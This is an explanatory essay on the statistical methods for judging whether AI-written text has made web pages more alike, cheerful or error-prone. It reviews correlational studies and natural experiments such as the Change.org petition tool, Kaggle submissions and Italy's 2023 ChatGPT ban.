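The team combined the fractions of text that Pangram labelled AI-generated and AI-assisted in each month, then correlated this monthly figure with each signal. The p-values in the table come from the paper. The paper doesn't give 95% intervals, so those in the table come from the standard formula, treating the 33 months as independent.

| Signal | Direction if the fear is right | Correlation | p-value | 95% interval |
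|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning | Positive | 0.47 | 0.004 | 0.15 to 0.70 |
| Refuted claims | Positive | −0.19 | 0.27 | −0.50 to 0.16 |
| Positive tone | Positive | 0.56 | 0.0003 | 0.27 to 0.76 |
| Links per 1,000 words | Negative | −0.12 | 0.48 | −0.44 to 0.23 |
| Compression | Positive | −0.02 | 0.89 | −0.36 to 0.33 |
| Similarity of style | Positive | 0.24 | 0.17 | −0.11 to 0.54 |

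Dolezal and colleagues describe the hypotheses about meaning and tone as confirmed. In their reading, AI text has so far made the web less varied in meaning and more cheerful without causing a surge in falsehoods. They think public worries about accuracy and style exceed the evidence, and suggest the more immediate danger is that readers will stop trusting anything they see online.

The printed p-values are slightly smaller than 33 months of data would give. With 33 months, a correlation of 0.47 should have a p-value of about 0.006, and a correlation of 0.56 should have one of about 0.0007. Together, the six p-values fit a series of about 36 months better, but August 2022 to May 2025 covers 34. The discrepancy is too small to change any of the conclusions, and the calculations below use 33 months.

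A correlation coefficient also doesn't show the size of the change. A rise of 0.002 in mean pairwise similarity and a rise of 0.02 can both produce a correlation of 0.47, depending on how much the monthly figures scatter. The paper reports no slopes, so readers can't tell how much similarity rose for each extra percentage point of AI share.

### Series that rise together

In *Why Do We Sometimes Get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926), the statistician George Udny Yule compared the death rate in England and Wales with the proportion of marriages that took place in the Church of England. Both fell between 1866 and 1911, and their correlation was 0.95, although there is no plausible reason to think that church weddings caused deaths.

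Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated pairs of unrelated series in which each value was the previous value plus a random step. With 50 values in each series, the usual test found a significant relation in about three-quarters of the pairs, instead of the expected 5%. Such series drift up or down for long stretches, so two that happen to drift at the same time look related.

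The AI share of .com pages rose from 1.1% in early 2021 to 9.4% in early 2026, according to half-yearly figures from Bestvater and colleagues. These figures have a correlation of 0.94 with the date, so they have the same correlation with anything that grew by a constant amount every six months, such as a person's age.

The AI share of new pages rose from about zero to 35% in less than three years, so correlating a signal with it is close to asking whether the signal was higher in 2025 than in 2022. AI could explain a rise, but so could a change in the kinds of site the Archive finds or in the mix of subjects.

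### Months that resemble their neighbours

The textbook p-value treats every month as a separate piece of evidence. If a big news story raises similarity in October and half of the effect lasts into November, the two months are partly the same observation. A common approximation for the effective number of months is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n \times \frac{1 - ab}{1 + ab}$$

where *a* and *b* are the persistence of the two series, meaning the correlation between each month's value and the next month's. The paper reports neither. A smoothly rising AI share might have a persistence of 0.95, and the table shows what would follow for three possible values for the signal.

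| Persistence of the signal (illustrative) | Effective months | p-value, similarity of meaning | p-value, positive tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 0.006 | 0.0007 |
| 0.2 | 22 | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Neither finding is significant if the signal's persistence (how strongly each month's figure is related to the last) is 0.5, but the original p-values hold if it is zero. Anyone with the monthly figures could calculate the persistence in a few minutes, and this would be the easiest way to improve the study.

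Standard corrections help but are not always enough. Liu and Shu got too many false alarms from a test that used 84 months of data and already applied Newey–West standard errors, which widen the margin of error when neighbouring months have similar values.

### Six chances to find something

A researcher who runs six independent tests has a 26% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05 even if there is no real effect. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 6 = 0.0083. Both positive findings pass this stricter threshold with either the printed or the recalculated p-values. Chance alone would produce two or more p-values below 0.05 in six such tests only about 3% of the time.

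Multiple testing is therefore a minor problem here, provided the p-values are correct. With a signal persistence of 0.2, tone would still pass the stricter threshold, but similarity would not. The correction covers only the tests that researchers report. Someone who tries three encoders and publishes the most striking result has run three tests of the same hypothesis, so it is good practice to choose the encoder and other settings before looking at the trend.

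### What a missing correlation can hide

The interval for style runs from −0.11 to 0.54, which includes both zero and 0.47, the correlation for meaning. A rough test of the difference between the two correlations gives a p-value of about 0.3. So although the correlation for meaning is significant and the one for style isn't, the data are poor evidence that meaning narrowed more than style did.

With 33 months of data, a study has a 40% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. Raising that chance to 80% would take 85 independent months, or about seven years. The result on false claims is even weaker, because each monthly figure came from about 30 claims at most.

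### When the detector and the signal overlap

A correlation can also appear because the detector and the signal respond to the same feature of a text. Pangram was trained on examples of AI writing, which is often polished and positive in tone, so it may detect positive AI pages more easily than others. Suppose 60% of AI pages are positive, and a detector catches 95% of those and 70% of the rest. About 67% of the AI pages it flags will be positive, compared with only 20% of those it misses. The missed pages are counted as human, which makes human writing look less positive than it is.

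This would distort the comparison between AI and human pages more than it would distort the monthly correlation. Pangram's commercial versions flag almost no text from before ChatGPT, so a change in how cheerfully people write could hardly have raised the measured AI share from zero to 35%.

The overlap is more direct in the study of writing complexity by Sourati and colleagues. The detector they used, Binoculars, flags predictable text, and one of their five measures of complexity is how unpredictable a text's words are. They argue that this matters little because the detector depends on the level of unpredictability, while they studied how much complexity varies between texts. This distinction reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the level and the variation can change together. For instance, the share of distinct words in a text can't exceed 100%, so texts that all move towards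 100% have less room to differ.

Researchers can use texts of known origin to check whether the detector and the measure of tone overlap. They can generate several hundred AI pages, run the detector on them, and compare the tone of the pages it catches with the tone of those it misses. They can also look at the few pages from before 2022 that it flags. If those are unusually cheerful, the detector is partly measuring cheerfulness.

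### Errors in the AI share

Some detector errors don't affect the correlation. If a detector always catches 70% of AI text and never flags human text, every monthly figure is 30% too low, but the correlation doesn't change. Random errors weaken the correlation. If they make up a fifth of the variance in the measured AI share, a true correlation of 0.60 falls to 0.60 × √0.8, or about 0.54. With thousands of pages a month and a 35-point rise in the AI share, they would make up far less than a fifth.

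Errors that change over time are more harmful than constant ones. If a detector misses more AI text as it becomes outdated, the measured AI share would level off while any effect on the signal kept growing. Old pages that the Archive discovers late can create a false correlation. In a month when many of them enter the sample, the measured AI share falls, and so does any signal on which old pages score lower, whether or not AI affects that signal.

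### Starting the series earlier

The series begins in August 2022, so it has only four months of data from before ChatGPT could have had an effect. Suppose a signal's monthly values scatter around a straight trend by one unit. If a researcher fits the trend to those four months and extends it to May 2025, 30 months after ChatGPT's release, the forecast has a standard error of about 14 units. With four years of data from before the release, the standard error would be about 0.6.

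Similarity between web pages may have started rising before AI-written text became common. Near-matching passages in scientific papers and shared phrasing at the CHI conference both began to rise in 2021. If web pages were already growing more similar in 2019, a correlation with the AI share after 2022 would be little evidence that AI-written text caused the rise.

The result can depend on the starting year. In the original Reddit analysis, the sudden shift towards uniformity was larger among conservatives than among progressives by 3.26 standard deviations (p = 0.002) when the series began in 2019. When Liu and Shu began it in 2021, the difference was 1.03 (p = 0.18). Since the Archive holds pages from long before 2022, a longer baseline takes little extra work for every signal except fact-checking.

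Extending the series by 18 months, to November 2026, would also raise the chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 from about 40% to 57%. The Decoder reports that Maty Bohacek, one of Dolezal's co-authors, said the team is working with the Internet Archive on a tool to track the AI share continuously. The team doesn't appear to have released newer figures by early December 2026.

A plateau in the AI share would reveal more about AI's effect than a longer rise. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. If AI articles make articles in general more alike, similarity among new articles should have stopped rising at about the same time, unless newer models write more uniformly than older ones. If the rise in similarity had some other cause, there would be no reason to expect it to stop then.

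### Removing the trend

Researchers usually handle Yule's problem by removing the trend. They either subtract a straight line from each series or correlate the changes from one month to the next, which is called differencing. In the earlier four-month example, where the correlation was 0.8, the AI share rose by exactly 10 points every month. Its monthly changes are therefore all the same, so a researcher who uses differencing can't calculate a correlation with similarity.

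The real series has nearly the same problem. The AI share rose by about one percentage point a month. If 3,000 pages a month survive the filters, random sampling error in each monthly change is about 1.2 points, so the measured changes are mostly noise. A significant correlation after differencing would be good evidence of a link, but a correlation near zero would mean little, because differencing would give roughly that result even if AI caused the whole trend.

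Subtracting a straight-line trend is just as sensitive to small differences. Suppose the AI share has a correlation of 0.97 with time, and similarity has a correlation of 0.47 with the AI share. If similarity has a correlation of 0.45 with time, removing both trends lowers its correlation with the AI share to 0.15 (p = 0.40). If its correlation with time is 0.40, removing them lowers it only to 0.37 (p = 0.04). A difference of 0.05, far smaller than the random error in a correlation from 33 months, would change whether the result is statistically significant at the 5% level.

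### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series keeps the trend and tests whether it changed at a particular date. The basic model is

$$y_t = b_0 + b_1 t + b_2 D_t + b_3 D_t (t - T) + e_t$$

where *y* is the signal in month *t*, *T* is the month of the event, and *D* is 0 before the event and 1 after it. The earlier trend is *b*<sub>1</sub>, any immediate jump is *b*<sub>2</sub>, the change in the slope is *b*<sub>3</sub>, and *e* is what the model leaves unexplained. If similarity had been rising by 0.0001 a month and then rises by 0.0003, *b*<sub>3</sub> is 0.0002, and after two years similarity is 0.0048 above its old path.

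Sourati and colleagues fitted a model of this form to their three series and let each month's error carry over part of the previous month's. For AI text, a change in slope is more believable than a jump, because people adopted ChatGPT gradually.

The weakness of an interrupted time series is its assumption that the earlier trend would have continued in a straight line. That assumption failed on Reddit, where comments had been getting shorter but then stopped shrinking. Liu and Shu separated the fast and slow movements in the Reddit series and found that similarity tracked comment length mainly in movements lasting more than 512 days. An interrupted time series uses those same slow movements to fit the earlier trend, so it is most sensitive to faults that build up over years.

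The method also relies on a single date for the whole web. Other things changed at the end of 2022, and a model with one break attributes all their effects to ChatGPT. Researchers can guard against this by including a comparison series that those changes should affect but AI should not.

### Leads, lags and Granger tests

Timing can help separate the possible explanations for a correlation between a signal and the AI share. If the signal changes because AI pages make up more of the sample, it should change in the same month as the AI share, since each AI page counts towards both. If people pick up habits from the AI text they read, human pages should change months or years later. If the signal moves before the AI share does, something else must have caused at least the initial change. Researchers can look for these patterns by shifting one series in time and measuring its correlation with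 the other, but they need to remove the trends first, because two rising series correlate strongly at any shift.

The Granger test is a formal version of this idea. Its model for the signal is

$$y_t = c + \sum_{k=1}^{L} a_k\, y_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{L} b_k\, x_{t-k} + e_t$$

Here *x* is the AI share and *L* is the number of past months in the model. If all the *b*s are zero, past AI use doesn't help predict the signal. Researchers test whether adding the *b* terms reduces the unexplained variation by more than adding the same number of useless terms would.

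Sourati and colleagues first checked whether each series drifted and differenced those that did, which protects against Yule's problem. They then used a standard criterion to choose *L* between one and 24 months. The selected value was five months for arXiv abstracts and 20 for the Reddit stories and Patch articles.

The published statistics imply that adding past AI use cut the unexplained variation in the arXiv series by about 16%, while five terms with no predictive value would have cut it by about 7%. For Reddit, the cut was about 78%, while 20 such terms would have cut it by about 49%. A version of the test that allows curved relationships gave the same pattern of results, but it used the same lags and months, so it adds little independent support.

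Letting the data choose *L* is risky because the criterion tends to pick too many lags when a series is short, and the p-value isn't adjusted for using the same data to select the model. Fixing one or two plausible delays in advance would be safer. The Granger test also uses only past months, so it can miss the most direct effect of AI pages on a monthly web sample, which happens in the same month.

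### Separating human pages from the mix

The average of a signal can change because AI pages replace human ones, because human pages change, or both. For a signal that each page has separately, such as tone, the monthly average is

$$\bar{y} = p\,\bar{y}_A + (1-p)\,\bar{y}_H$$

where *p* is the AI share and the two averages on the right are those of AI and human pages. Plotting the three quantities on the right month by month would be more informative than the single correlation. Dolezal and colleagues give the two averages only for the whole period, but even those allow a useful check.

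If the tone scores of 0.70 for AI pages and 0.34 for human pages are shares of positive pages and stayed constant, a steady rise in the AI share from zero to 35% should have raised the overall share of positive pages from 34% to about 47%. With 3,000 pages a month, random error is less than one percentage point, so the correlation between tone and the AI share should have been about 0.97, but the team found 0.56.

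The paper doesn't report how many pages remained each month after filtering. Random error alone would lower the correlation to 0.56 only if about 80 pages remained each month, and the team aimed for 10,000 addresses. More likely, something else changed the tone of new pages by several points from month to month, or the gap between the groups varied.

One explanation is that cheerful sites were the first to use AI. Suppose shops have always written upbeat pages and now have a model write them. Their pages move from the human group to the AI group. This makes the AI group cheerful and the human group less so, but the web as a whole is no more cheerful than before. The gap between AI and human pages would be real, even though much of the predicted rise never happened. Researchers could test this directly by following the same sites before and after they started using AI.

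The correlation between the AI share and similarity of meaning is 0.47, about what a small effect from mixing AI and human pages would produce. If AI pages are no closer to human pages than human pages are to each other, average similarity should rise by about 4% at an AI share of 35%. With a random error of 0.001 in each month's figure, that rise would give a correlation of about 0.5. A gradual change in the subjects of new pages could produce a similar correlation.

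The average for pages the detector labels as human-written can show whether human writing itself is changing, as long as few of those pages were actually written by AI.

### Many series instead of one

A single series for the whole web doesn't let researchers separate the effect of the AI share from that of everything else that rose in the same years. They can do better with a panel, which follows many topics or groups of sites over the same months. They fit a model with a separate starting level for each topic or group and a monthly shift common to all of them, then test whether the signal changed more where the AI share rose more.

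Suppose the AI share among new shop pages rises by 30 percentage points and their similarity by 0.006, while among new hobby pages the AI share rises by 10 points and similarity by 0.004. The shop pages gained 20 more points of AI share and 0.002 more similarity, or 0.0001 per point. At that rate, AI accounts for 0.003 of the rise in similarity among shop pages and 0.001 among hobby pages. The remaining 0.003 in each group would have happened without AI. This calculation holds only if similarity would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups.

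AI use differs enough between parts of the web for a panel study, but the samples that Bestvater and colleagues drew are too small for one. Their .edu figure for early 2026 comes from about 16 flagged pages out of 1,571, and their .gov figure from about five out of 669, so a few more flagged pages could change either figure a lot. A panel study would need a separate, larger sample from each part of the web.

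### Testing for no important change

To show that a fear is unfounded, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose the smallest effect that would matter, then check whether every value in the 90% confidence interval for the measured effect is smaller than that in either direction. This is the same as running two tests at the 5% level, one to show that the effect isn't too high and one to show that it isn't too low.

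None of the four nonsignificant results rules out correlations beyond ±0.3. Even the correlation for compression, −0.02, has a 90% interval from −0.31 to 0.27. A study would need about 211 independent months of data, or more than 17 years, to have an 80% chance of ruling out correlations beyond ±0.2 if the true correlation is zero.

Comparing AI and human pages directly is far quicker, and it gives the limit a practical meaning. Suppose researchers decide that a difference of fewer than two links per 1,000 words is unimportant, and that link counts have a standard deviation of 30. With 5,000 pages in each group, all collected in a single month, the 90% interval extends about one link either side of the measured difference. If the measured difference is smaller than one link, the whole interval then falls within the two-link limit.

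## Study designs that come closer to showing cause

Comparing the web with its own past can show that it changed, but to show that AI caused the change, researchers also need a good estimate of what would have happened without AI. For example, *Platform Content Convergence* (2025) reports that the average pairwise similarity of Airbnb listings differed significantly before and after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT could have caused that difference, but so could a new kind of host or a change to Airbnb's listing form.

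A comparison group that AI reached later, or not at all, can supply the missing estimate. Suppose the average similarity of posts rises from 0.24 to 0.31 in countries that get an AI writing tool, and from 0.24 to 0.25 in a country that doesn't. Whatever raised similarity in the country without the tool probably acted in the others too, so a difference-in-differences analysis subtracts it:

$$\text{effect} = (0.31 - 0.24) - (0.25 - 0.24) = 0.06$$

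Comparing changes in a group that has an AI writing tool with changes in one that doesn't works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the two groups followed parallel trends before the tool was introduced. Without a comparison group, they can follow the same people or sites over time. This rules out a change in who is writing as the explanation, but not other changes that affected everyone at once.

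### An AI writing tool on Change.org

Change.org is a website where anyone can start a petition. On 2 October 2023, after a six-month trial, it gave all writers in the United States, Britain and Canada a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. Australians got the tool only in late December, apparently because of internal logistics. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used the eleven weeks in between as a natural experiment. It compared about 42,000 petitions from those weeks with 237,000 from before the trial, using Australia as the comparison group.

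The team measured the effect of having access to the tool, whether or not people used it. Detector errors therefore can't bias the main estimates, and neither can differences in writing between people who choose to use AI and people who don't.

| Measure | Before the tool | Estimated effect of access | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise similarity | 0.240 | +0.056 | 0.049 to 0.063 |
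| Median length, in words | 110 | +54 | 47 to 60 |
| Median reading level, in US school grades | 8 | +1.5 | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| Petitions with a comment within 30 days | 35% | −2.5 points | −6.4 to 1.3 |
| Petitions with at least ten signatures | 39% | −5.3 points | −11.6 to 1.0 |

The rise in similarity is 23% of the earlier average. A shift in topics probably didn't cause it, because the mix of 13 broad topics hardly changed. But verbs such as "implement" and "establish" became much more common in titles, and titles became less concrete.

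The petitions did no better, and may have done worse. The fall in comments could easily be chance. The p-value for the drop in signatures is 0.001 if random errors are related only within each month, and 0.074 if they are related within each country, the assumption used for the interval in the table. With only four countries, neither figure is very reliable. Across all four countries, the share of petitions with ten signatures fell only from 39% to 37%, so part of the estimated drop probably comes from a rise in Australia. Australia held a national referendum in the second week of the comparison, which could have affected how Australians signed petitions.

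A fluke in Australia is less likely to explain the changes in the text. The team found similar results for text features when it built a comparison group from Australia, New Zealand and India. The gap in style between Australia and the other countries also narrowed in late December, when Australians got the tool.

Well-written petitions could still get few signatures. Graduate students rated 417 petitions, and those from after the tool's launch scored 0.70 points higher for writing quality on a five-point scale and 0.66 points higher for persuasiveness. This part of the study compared petitions from before and after the launch with no comparison group, so it is weaker evidence than the rest. Corpus and colleagues suggest that the tool may have polished the prose without adding substance, that readers may have suspected AI, or that writers who had put in less work may have done less to promote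 their petitions. A study that judged quality only from the text would have concluded that the tool helped.

Many Australians in the comparison group were evidently already using ChatGPT or a similar tool. In the last week before they got the built-in tool, a classifier flagged 27.7% of their petitions as AI-generated, compared with 67.9% in the other countries. Some of those flags were mistakes, since the classifier also flagged 8.8% of petitions in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The study therefore measured the effect of building an AI tool into the site when others were already available. Going from no AI to the built-in tool would probably have had a larger effect.

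### Whether longer petitions explain the rise

Access to the tool made the median petition 49% longer, and longer texts can get higher similarity scores even when their content is no more alike. Difference-in-differences doesn't remove this length effect from the estimate, because it subtracts only lengthening that happened everywhere, and here the tool itself caused the extra length.

Liu and Shu list the petition study among those this error could affect, but they didn't reanalyse it or test its encoder, a large model from OpenAI. Their Reddit experiments suggest roughly how large the error could be. When they cut the same comments to different lengths, average similarity under the encoder BGE rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150. If equal percentage increases in length always raise similarity by the same amount, making texts 49% longer would add about 0.024, or two-fifths of the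 rise on Change.org. Under another encoder, mpnet, similarity showed no steady change with length. If the OpenAI encoder behaves like mpnet, length would explain none of the rise.

OpenAI's encoder could behave like either of these, or be more sensitive than both. If it behaves like BGE, a rise of about 0.032, or 13%, would remain. The tool probably made petitions more alike, but by less than 23%. Researchers could measure how much of the 0.056 comes from length alone with a length placebo built from petitions written before the trial.

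### Following the same people

A site's text can change because its writers change. Liu and Shu found that people who joined Reddit's conservative forum after December 2022 wrote 73% of its later comments, and that newcomers' comments were slightly more alike than those of established users. Researchers can rule out this explanation by following the same people over time.

Corpus and colleagues compared the first and second petitions of 4,611 people in the United States, Britain and Canada. The second petition was 39% longer among people who gained access to the tool between the two, and 6% longer among people who had no access for either. Because the comparison follows the same people, new petition writers can't explain the growth in length. The evidence on success is much weaker. The odds of getting a comment fell by 25% among people who gained access and by 18% among people who never had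 it, and a gap that small could easily be chance.

Burtch studied programmers on Kaggle over a longer period. They compete in contests to make the best predictions from the same data, and many publish their code. He collected 61,565 submissions to 285 contests from 2019 to mid-2026 and compared each with others in the same contest. He measured wording from the frequencies of words and word pairs in the code, and approach with an encoder trained to find code that does the same job. To check that the two measures captured different things, he tested them on programs that combined five methods with five ways of naming variables. The wording measure grouped the programs by naming style, and the encoder grouped them by method.

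After ChatGPT's release, the average distance in wording fell by 0.0017 a month relative to its earlier trend (95% interval 0.0005 to 0.0029). That is a fall of about 0.07 over three and a half years, from a starting level of 0.78. The average distance in approach fell by an estimated 0.0007 a month, but the interval runs from a fall of 0.0021 to a rise of 0.0006. That interval includes the 0.0017 estimated for wording, so average distances alone don't show that approach converged less than wording.

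Effective rank, which counts the independent directions in which submissions vary, shows a clearer difference between wording and approach than average distances do. For wording, it fell by 0.160 a month relative to its earlier trend. For approach, the estimate was a rise of 0.044, which could be due to chance. Effective rank also avoids a problem with the average distances, which Burtch centred and rescaled. The same step reversed a real effect in the story experiment.

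The difference also holds among veterans, programmers who had published on Kaggle before ChatGPT existed. Burtch compared each veteran with their own earlier work and found that, by early 2026, their distance from other contestants had fallen by 0.032 in wording (p = 0.04) but by only 0.002 in approach (p = 0.92).

Because ChatGPT became available to nearly all contestants at once, the study has no untreated group. However, AI use varied between contests, which provides a partial substitute. A ten-percentage-point higher AI share was associated with a 0.017 lower wording distance and a 0.009 lower approach distance (p = 0.028). This suggests that approaches also converged somewhat, about half as much as wording did.

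### What people leave to the model

Kaggle submissions converge most clearly in their choice of seed, a number that programs often start from when making random choices so that other people can reproduce the results. Programmers generally treat the exact value as unimportant, and many choose 42 as a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. In May 2026, 91.9% of the submissions that set a seed used 42 at least once.

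The share was already growing by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT. The paper's text gives the later growth as 0.92 points a month, but in its regression table 0.92 is the increase over the earlier trend, so the total is about 1.2. Only the higher figure fits a rise from 42% at ChatGPT's release to about 92% in May 2026.

Burtch explains these results by what people specify in their requests. A programmer may tell the model which prediction method to use but say nothing about the random seed, the names of variables or how to load the data. The model fills these in with its usual choices, so those parts of the code converge, while the choices people make themselves stay varied. Consistent with this explanation, convergence was strongest in variable names and in routine code for loading, rearranging and plotting data, and Burtch found none in the commands that call machine-learning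 methods.

The same reasoning should apply to prose, but people will often leave different choices to the model. A plumber who asks for a page about boiler repairs may supply the prices and the towns served, which will differ from other plumbers' pages. If the plumber leaves the advice to the model, the same list of warning signs may appear on hundreds of sites. The model would supply most of the ideas on such a page, whereas in code it filled in the routine parts.

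Kaggle contestants also see their scores quickly and are rewarded for standing out, so they have a reason to try methods nobody else has used. Burtch expects approaches to converge more where people have little incentive to be original, and much of the commercial web is like that. So the study is good evidence that wording can converge while ideas stay varied, but it doesn't show that this has happened on the web. In laboratory experiments where writers took story ideas from a model, the ideas became more alike, which fits Burtch's expectation.

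### Sites that switched to AI

Researchers can also follow websites over time, since their old pages are usually still available for comparison. He and Govindan found that about 14% of the sites they could compare shifted towards machine-like text after ChatGPT's release. To be compared, a site needed at least four dated pages from before the release and four from after it. A site counted as shifted if at least three-quarters of its later pages looked more machine-written than at least three-quarters of its earlier ones.

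Chance can't explain so many shifts, but some sites may drift towards more predictable prose for ordinary reasons, such as a new writer or stricter templates. The team could estimate this drift by running the same test on older pages with a made-up release date, such as 2018, or by counting the sites that moved in the opposite direction.

Fact-checkers could measure the effect on quality by comparing sites that switched to AI-written content with similar sites that never did. If the share of false claims rose from 4% to 9% on the sites that switched and from 4% to 6% on the others, the estimated effect would be an increase of three percentage points.

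The main danger is that sites adopt AI alongside other changes. Among WordPress sites, 20.1% of those that switched to AI also changed their visual theme, compared with 14.0% of sites that weren't mostly AI-written. A magazine that loses money might sack its editors, sell its name and start using AI within a few months, and everything that followed would be attributed to AI in the comparison.

Researchers could leave out sites that changed owners and check whether errors were already rising in the two years before the switch to AI. They could also compare sites that switched in 2023 with similar sites that switched in 2025, using the period before the later group switched. Both groups eventually chose AI, so they are probably more alike than sites that adopted it and sites that avoid it. Researchers should take the older articles from copies archived before the switch, since a site may have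 rewritten them.

Such a study needs more fact-checking than a direct comparison of AI and human pages, because it has to estimate four error rates instead of two. Under the earlier assumptions (a rise from 5% to 10%, with five partly related claims per page), researchers would have to check about 5,200 claims instead of 1,550. At 100 seconds per claim, that would take about 145 hours, which a modest research grant could cover.

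### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

A ban lets researchers study the effect of removing AI rather than introducing it. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and Italians regained access in late April. Because the ban was sudden and unrelated to the quality of anyone's writing, researchers quickly used it as a natural experiment. For example, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian companies with more exposure to the technology underperformed less exposed ones by about 9% during the ban.

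Studies of programmers have found effects in opposite directions. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared more than 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. In the first two working days of the ban, less experienced Italians became about 10% more likely to produce something, and the quality of their work also rose. Experienced Italians did slightly less routine work. By contrast, *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that productivity among Italian users fell by 8.7%.

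An earlier version of the GitHub study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), found that Italians who listed an employer or other organisation became about 50% less likely to release software in those two days. The later paper replaces it and provides better evidence because it uses a larger sample and a wider range of measures. But the change in conclusion shows that results from a few days of data can be fragile.

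Many Italians probably got around the ban. During it, searches for virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country, rose, as did use of Tor, a program for anonymous browsing. The coding assistant Copilot also remained available. If AI text makes a post five points worse on a 100-point scale, and a ban cuts the AI share of posts from 20% to 12%, average quality rises by 0.4 points, while ending all AI use would raise it by one point.

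Researchers can correct for this if they measure the AI share before and during the ban. Dividing the change in quality by the change in the AI share gives 0.4 / 0.08, which recovers the five points. The correction assumes that the ban affected posts only through AI use. In their earlier paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that programmers lost time looking for workarounds, which would violate this assumption.

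The ban also came too early to reveal much about the web's diversity. The classifier in the petition study flagged 8.8% of petitions in early 2022 and 11.0% just before April 2023, which suggests that only about 2% were AI-generated by then. If the AI share was similar on other sites, even a perfectly enforced ban would have barely changed average similarity.

Gu and Spann (2025), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews*, come closest to a test on ordinary online writing. They compared TripAdvisor reviews of hotels in Italy with reviews of hotels in Germany and France, and their results suggest that access to ChatGPT increased the number of reviews people wrote on desktop computers. They did not measure the reviews' similarity or quality. Researchers could use the same reviews to measure similarity, but they would need to know where the reviewers were when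 they wrote, since many guests at Italian hotels post their reviews after returning home to another country.

Outages of AI services offer a similar test on a smaller scale. They happen without warning and usually end before many people can find a workaround. Researchers could compare posts from those hours with posts from the same hours in other weeks. However, some people would wait and post later, so the posts that still appeared would come disproportionately from people who didn't need AI.

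### From one platform to the open web

Even a perfect study of Change.org would not settle the question for the whole web, partly because the site's writers all had the same AI tool with the same hidden instructions. The mixing formula gives a rough estimate of how the result might apply elsewhere. If an AI petition is no more similar to a human one than two human petitions are to each other, the 0.056 rise implies that two AI petitions are about 0.15 more similar than two human ones. If a site's AI share rose from zero to 35%, the share among new web pages, about 12% of pairs would be two AI texts, and average similarity would rise by about 0.018. The rise would probably be even smaller if people used several different models.

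The people who adopt AI on the open web also differ from those who don't. AI text is most common on commercial sites that few other sites link to. A study of those sites could correctly find that AI improved their pages, since many were poor to begin with, but the finding might not apply to a specialist magazine.

A study of existing writers also misses pages that nobody would have written without AI. The number of people writing petitions on Change.org showed no clear change, perhaps because petitions don't earn their authors money. Websites, however, can earn more by publishing more pages, and He and Govindan found that sites dominated by AI text sped up their publishing while others slowed down. A before-and-after comparison of the same pages leaves out these extra pages because they have no earlier version.

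Human writers may also imitate AI phrasing. If Australians had read American petitions and copied their style, petitions in both groups would have grown more alike, and subtracting the Australian change would have hidden part of the effect. Imitation might also cause detectors to flag human writing as AI-generated.

Researchers could test whether people imitate AI writing by tracking words that models use for a while and then drop. If people had adopted such a word, it should stay common after models stop using it. "Delve" became more common in CHI papers and then declined, which suggests that few authors had made it a lasting habit. But this is only one word, and some people probably avoided it once it became a well-known sign of AI.

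Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. Suppose a site has 50 pages that readers rate 7 out of 10 and 50 that they rate 4, for an average of 5.5. AI improves the weaker pages to 6, which raises the average to 6.5, and then the owner adds 50 AI pages rated 3.5. The average is 5.5 again, even though half the original pages have improved and a third of the site is now worse than any page was before. For creative goods such as images, music and writing, Goldberg and Lam (2025) report that AI products crowded out other products, but so many new AI producers entered that overall quality and variety rose.

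### A design that could answer the question

The best test would be an experiment run by a company that hosts small-business websites. The company would group its customers by trade and area, such as dentists in Ohio or florists in Kent, and pick half of the groups at random. Customers in those groups would get a prominent AI writing tool for a year, while the rest would use the same editor without it.

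Researchers would collect every page the customers published, including pages on sites created after the study began, and compare whole groups. This would capture both changed and additional pages, and random selection would keep differences between willing and unwilling adopters from biasing the result. Researchers would measure similarity among pages of similar length, count the distinct points and examples in each group, and fact-check a sample. They would report results separately for old sites, new sites and sites that closed, since opposite effects could cancel out in a combined result.

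They would also collect pages by non-customers in the same trades and areas. If human-written pages moved towards AI phrasing more in the groups with the tool than in the groups without it, that would be good evidence of imitation. Some people in every group would use ChatGPT anyway, so the researchers would have to measure the AI share in both halves and correct for the overlap, as with the Italian ban.

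Such an experiment is feasible. If the groups' average similarities have a standard deviation of 0.05, 200 groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02, about a third of the rise on Change.org. Persuading a company to withhold a popular feature for a year and publish the results would be harder.

Without a company's help, researchers could compare countries and languages with different access to ChatGPT. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compares Wikipedia activity in languages whose speakers could use ChatGPT with activity in six languages from countries where it was banned, restricted or unavailable. A study of the open web could make the same comparison using archived pages and several years of data from before 2022. It would have weaknesses, because countries without access differ from the others in many other ways, people there may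 use workarounds or local models, and detectors are less accurate in languages other than English.

That comparison also gets harder as AI spreads, because fewer places remain without it. Changes in how strongly a site promotes AI can still provide a test. By early 2026, Change.org was showing some visitors a home page where the only way to start a petition was with the AI tool. If the site chose those visitors at random, it already has data from a better experiment than any outside team could run.
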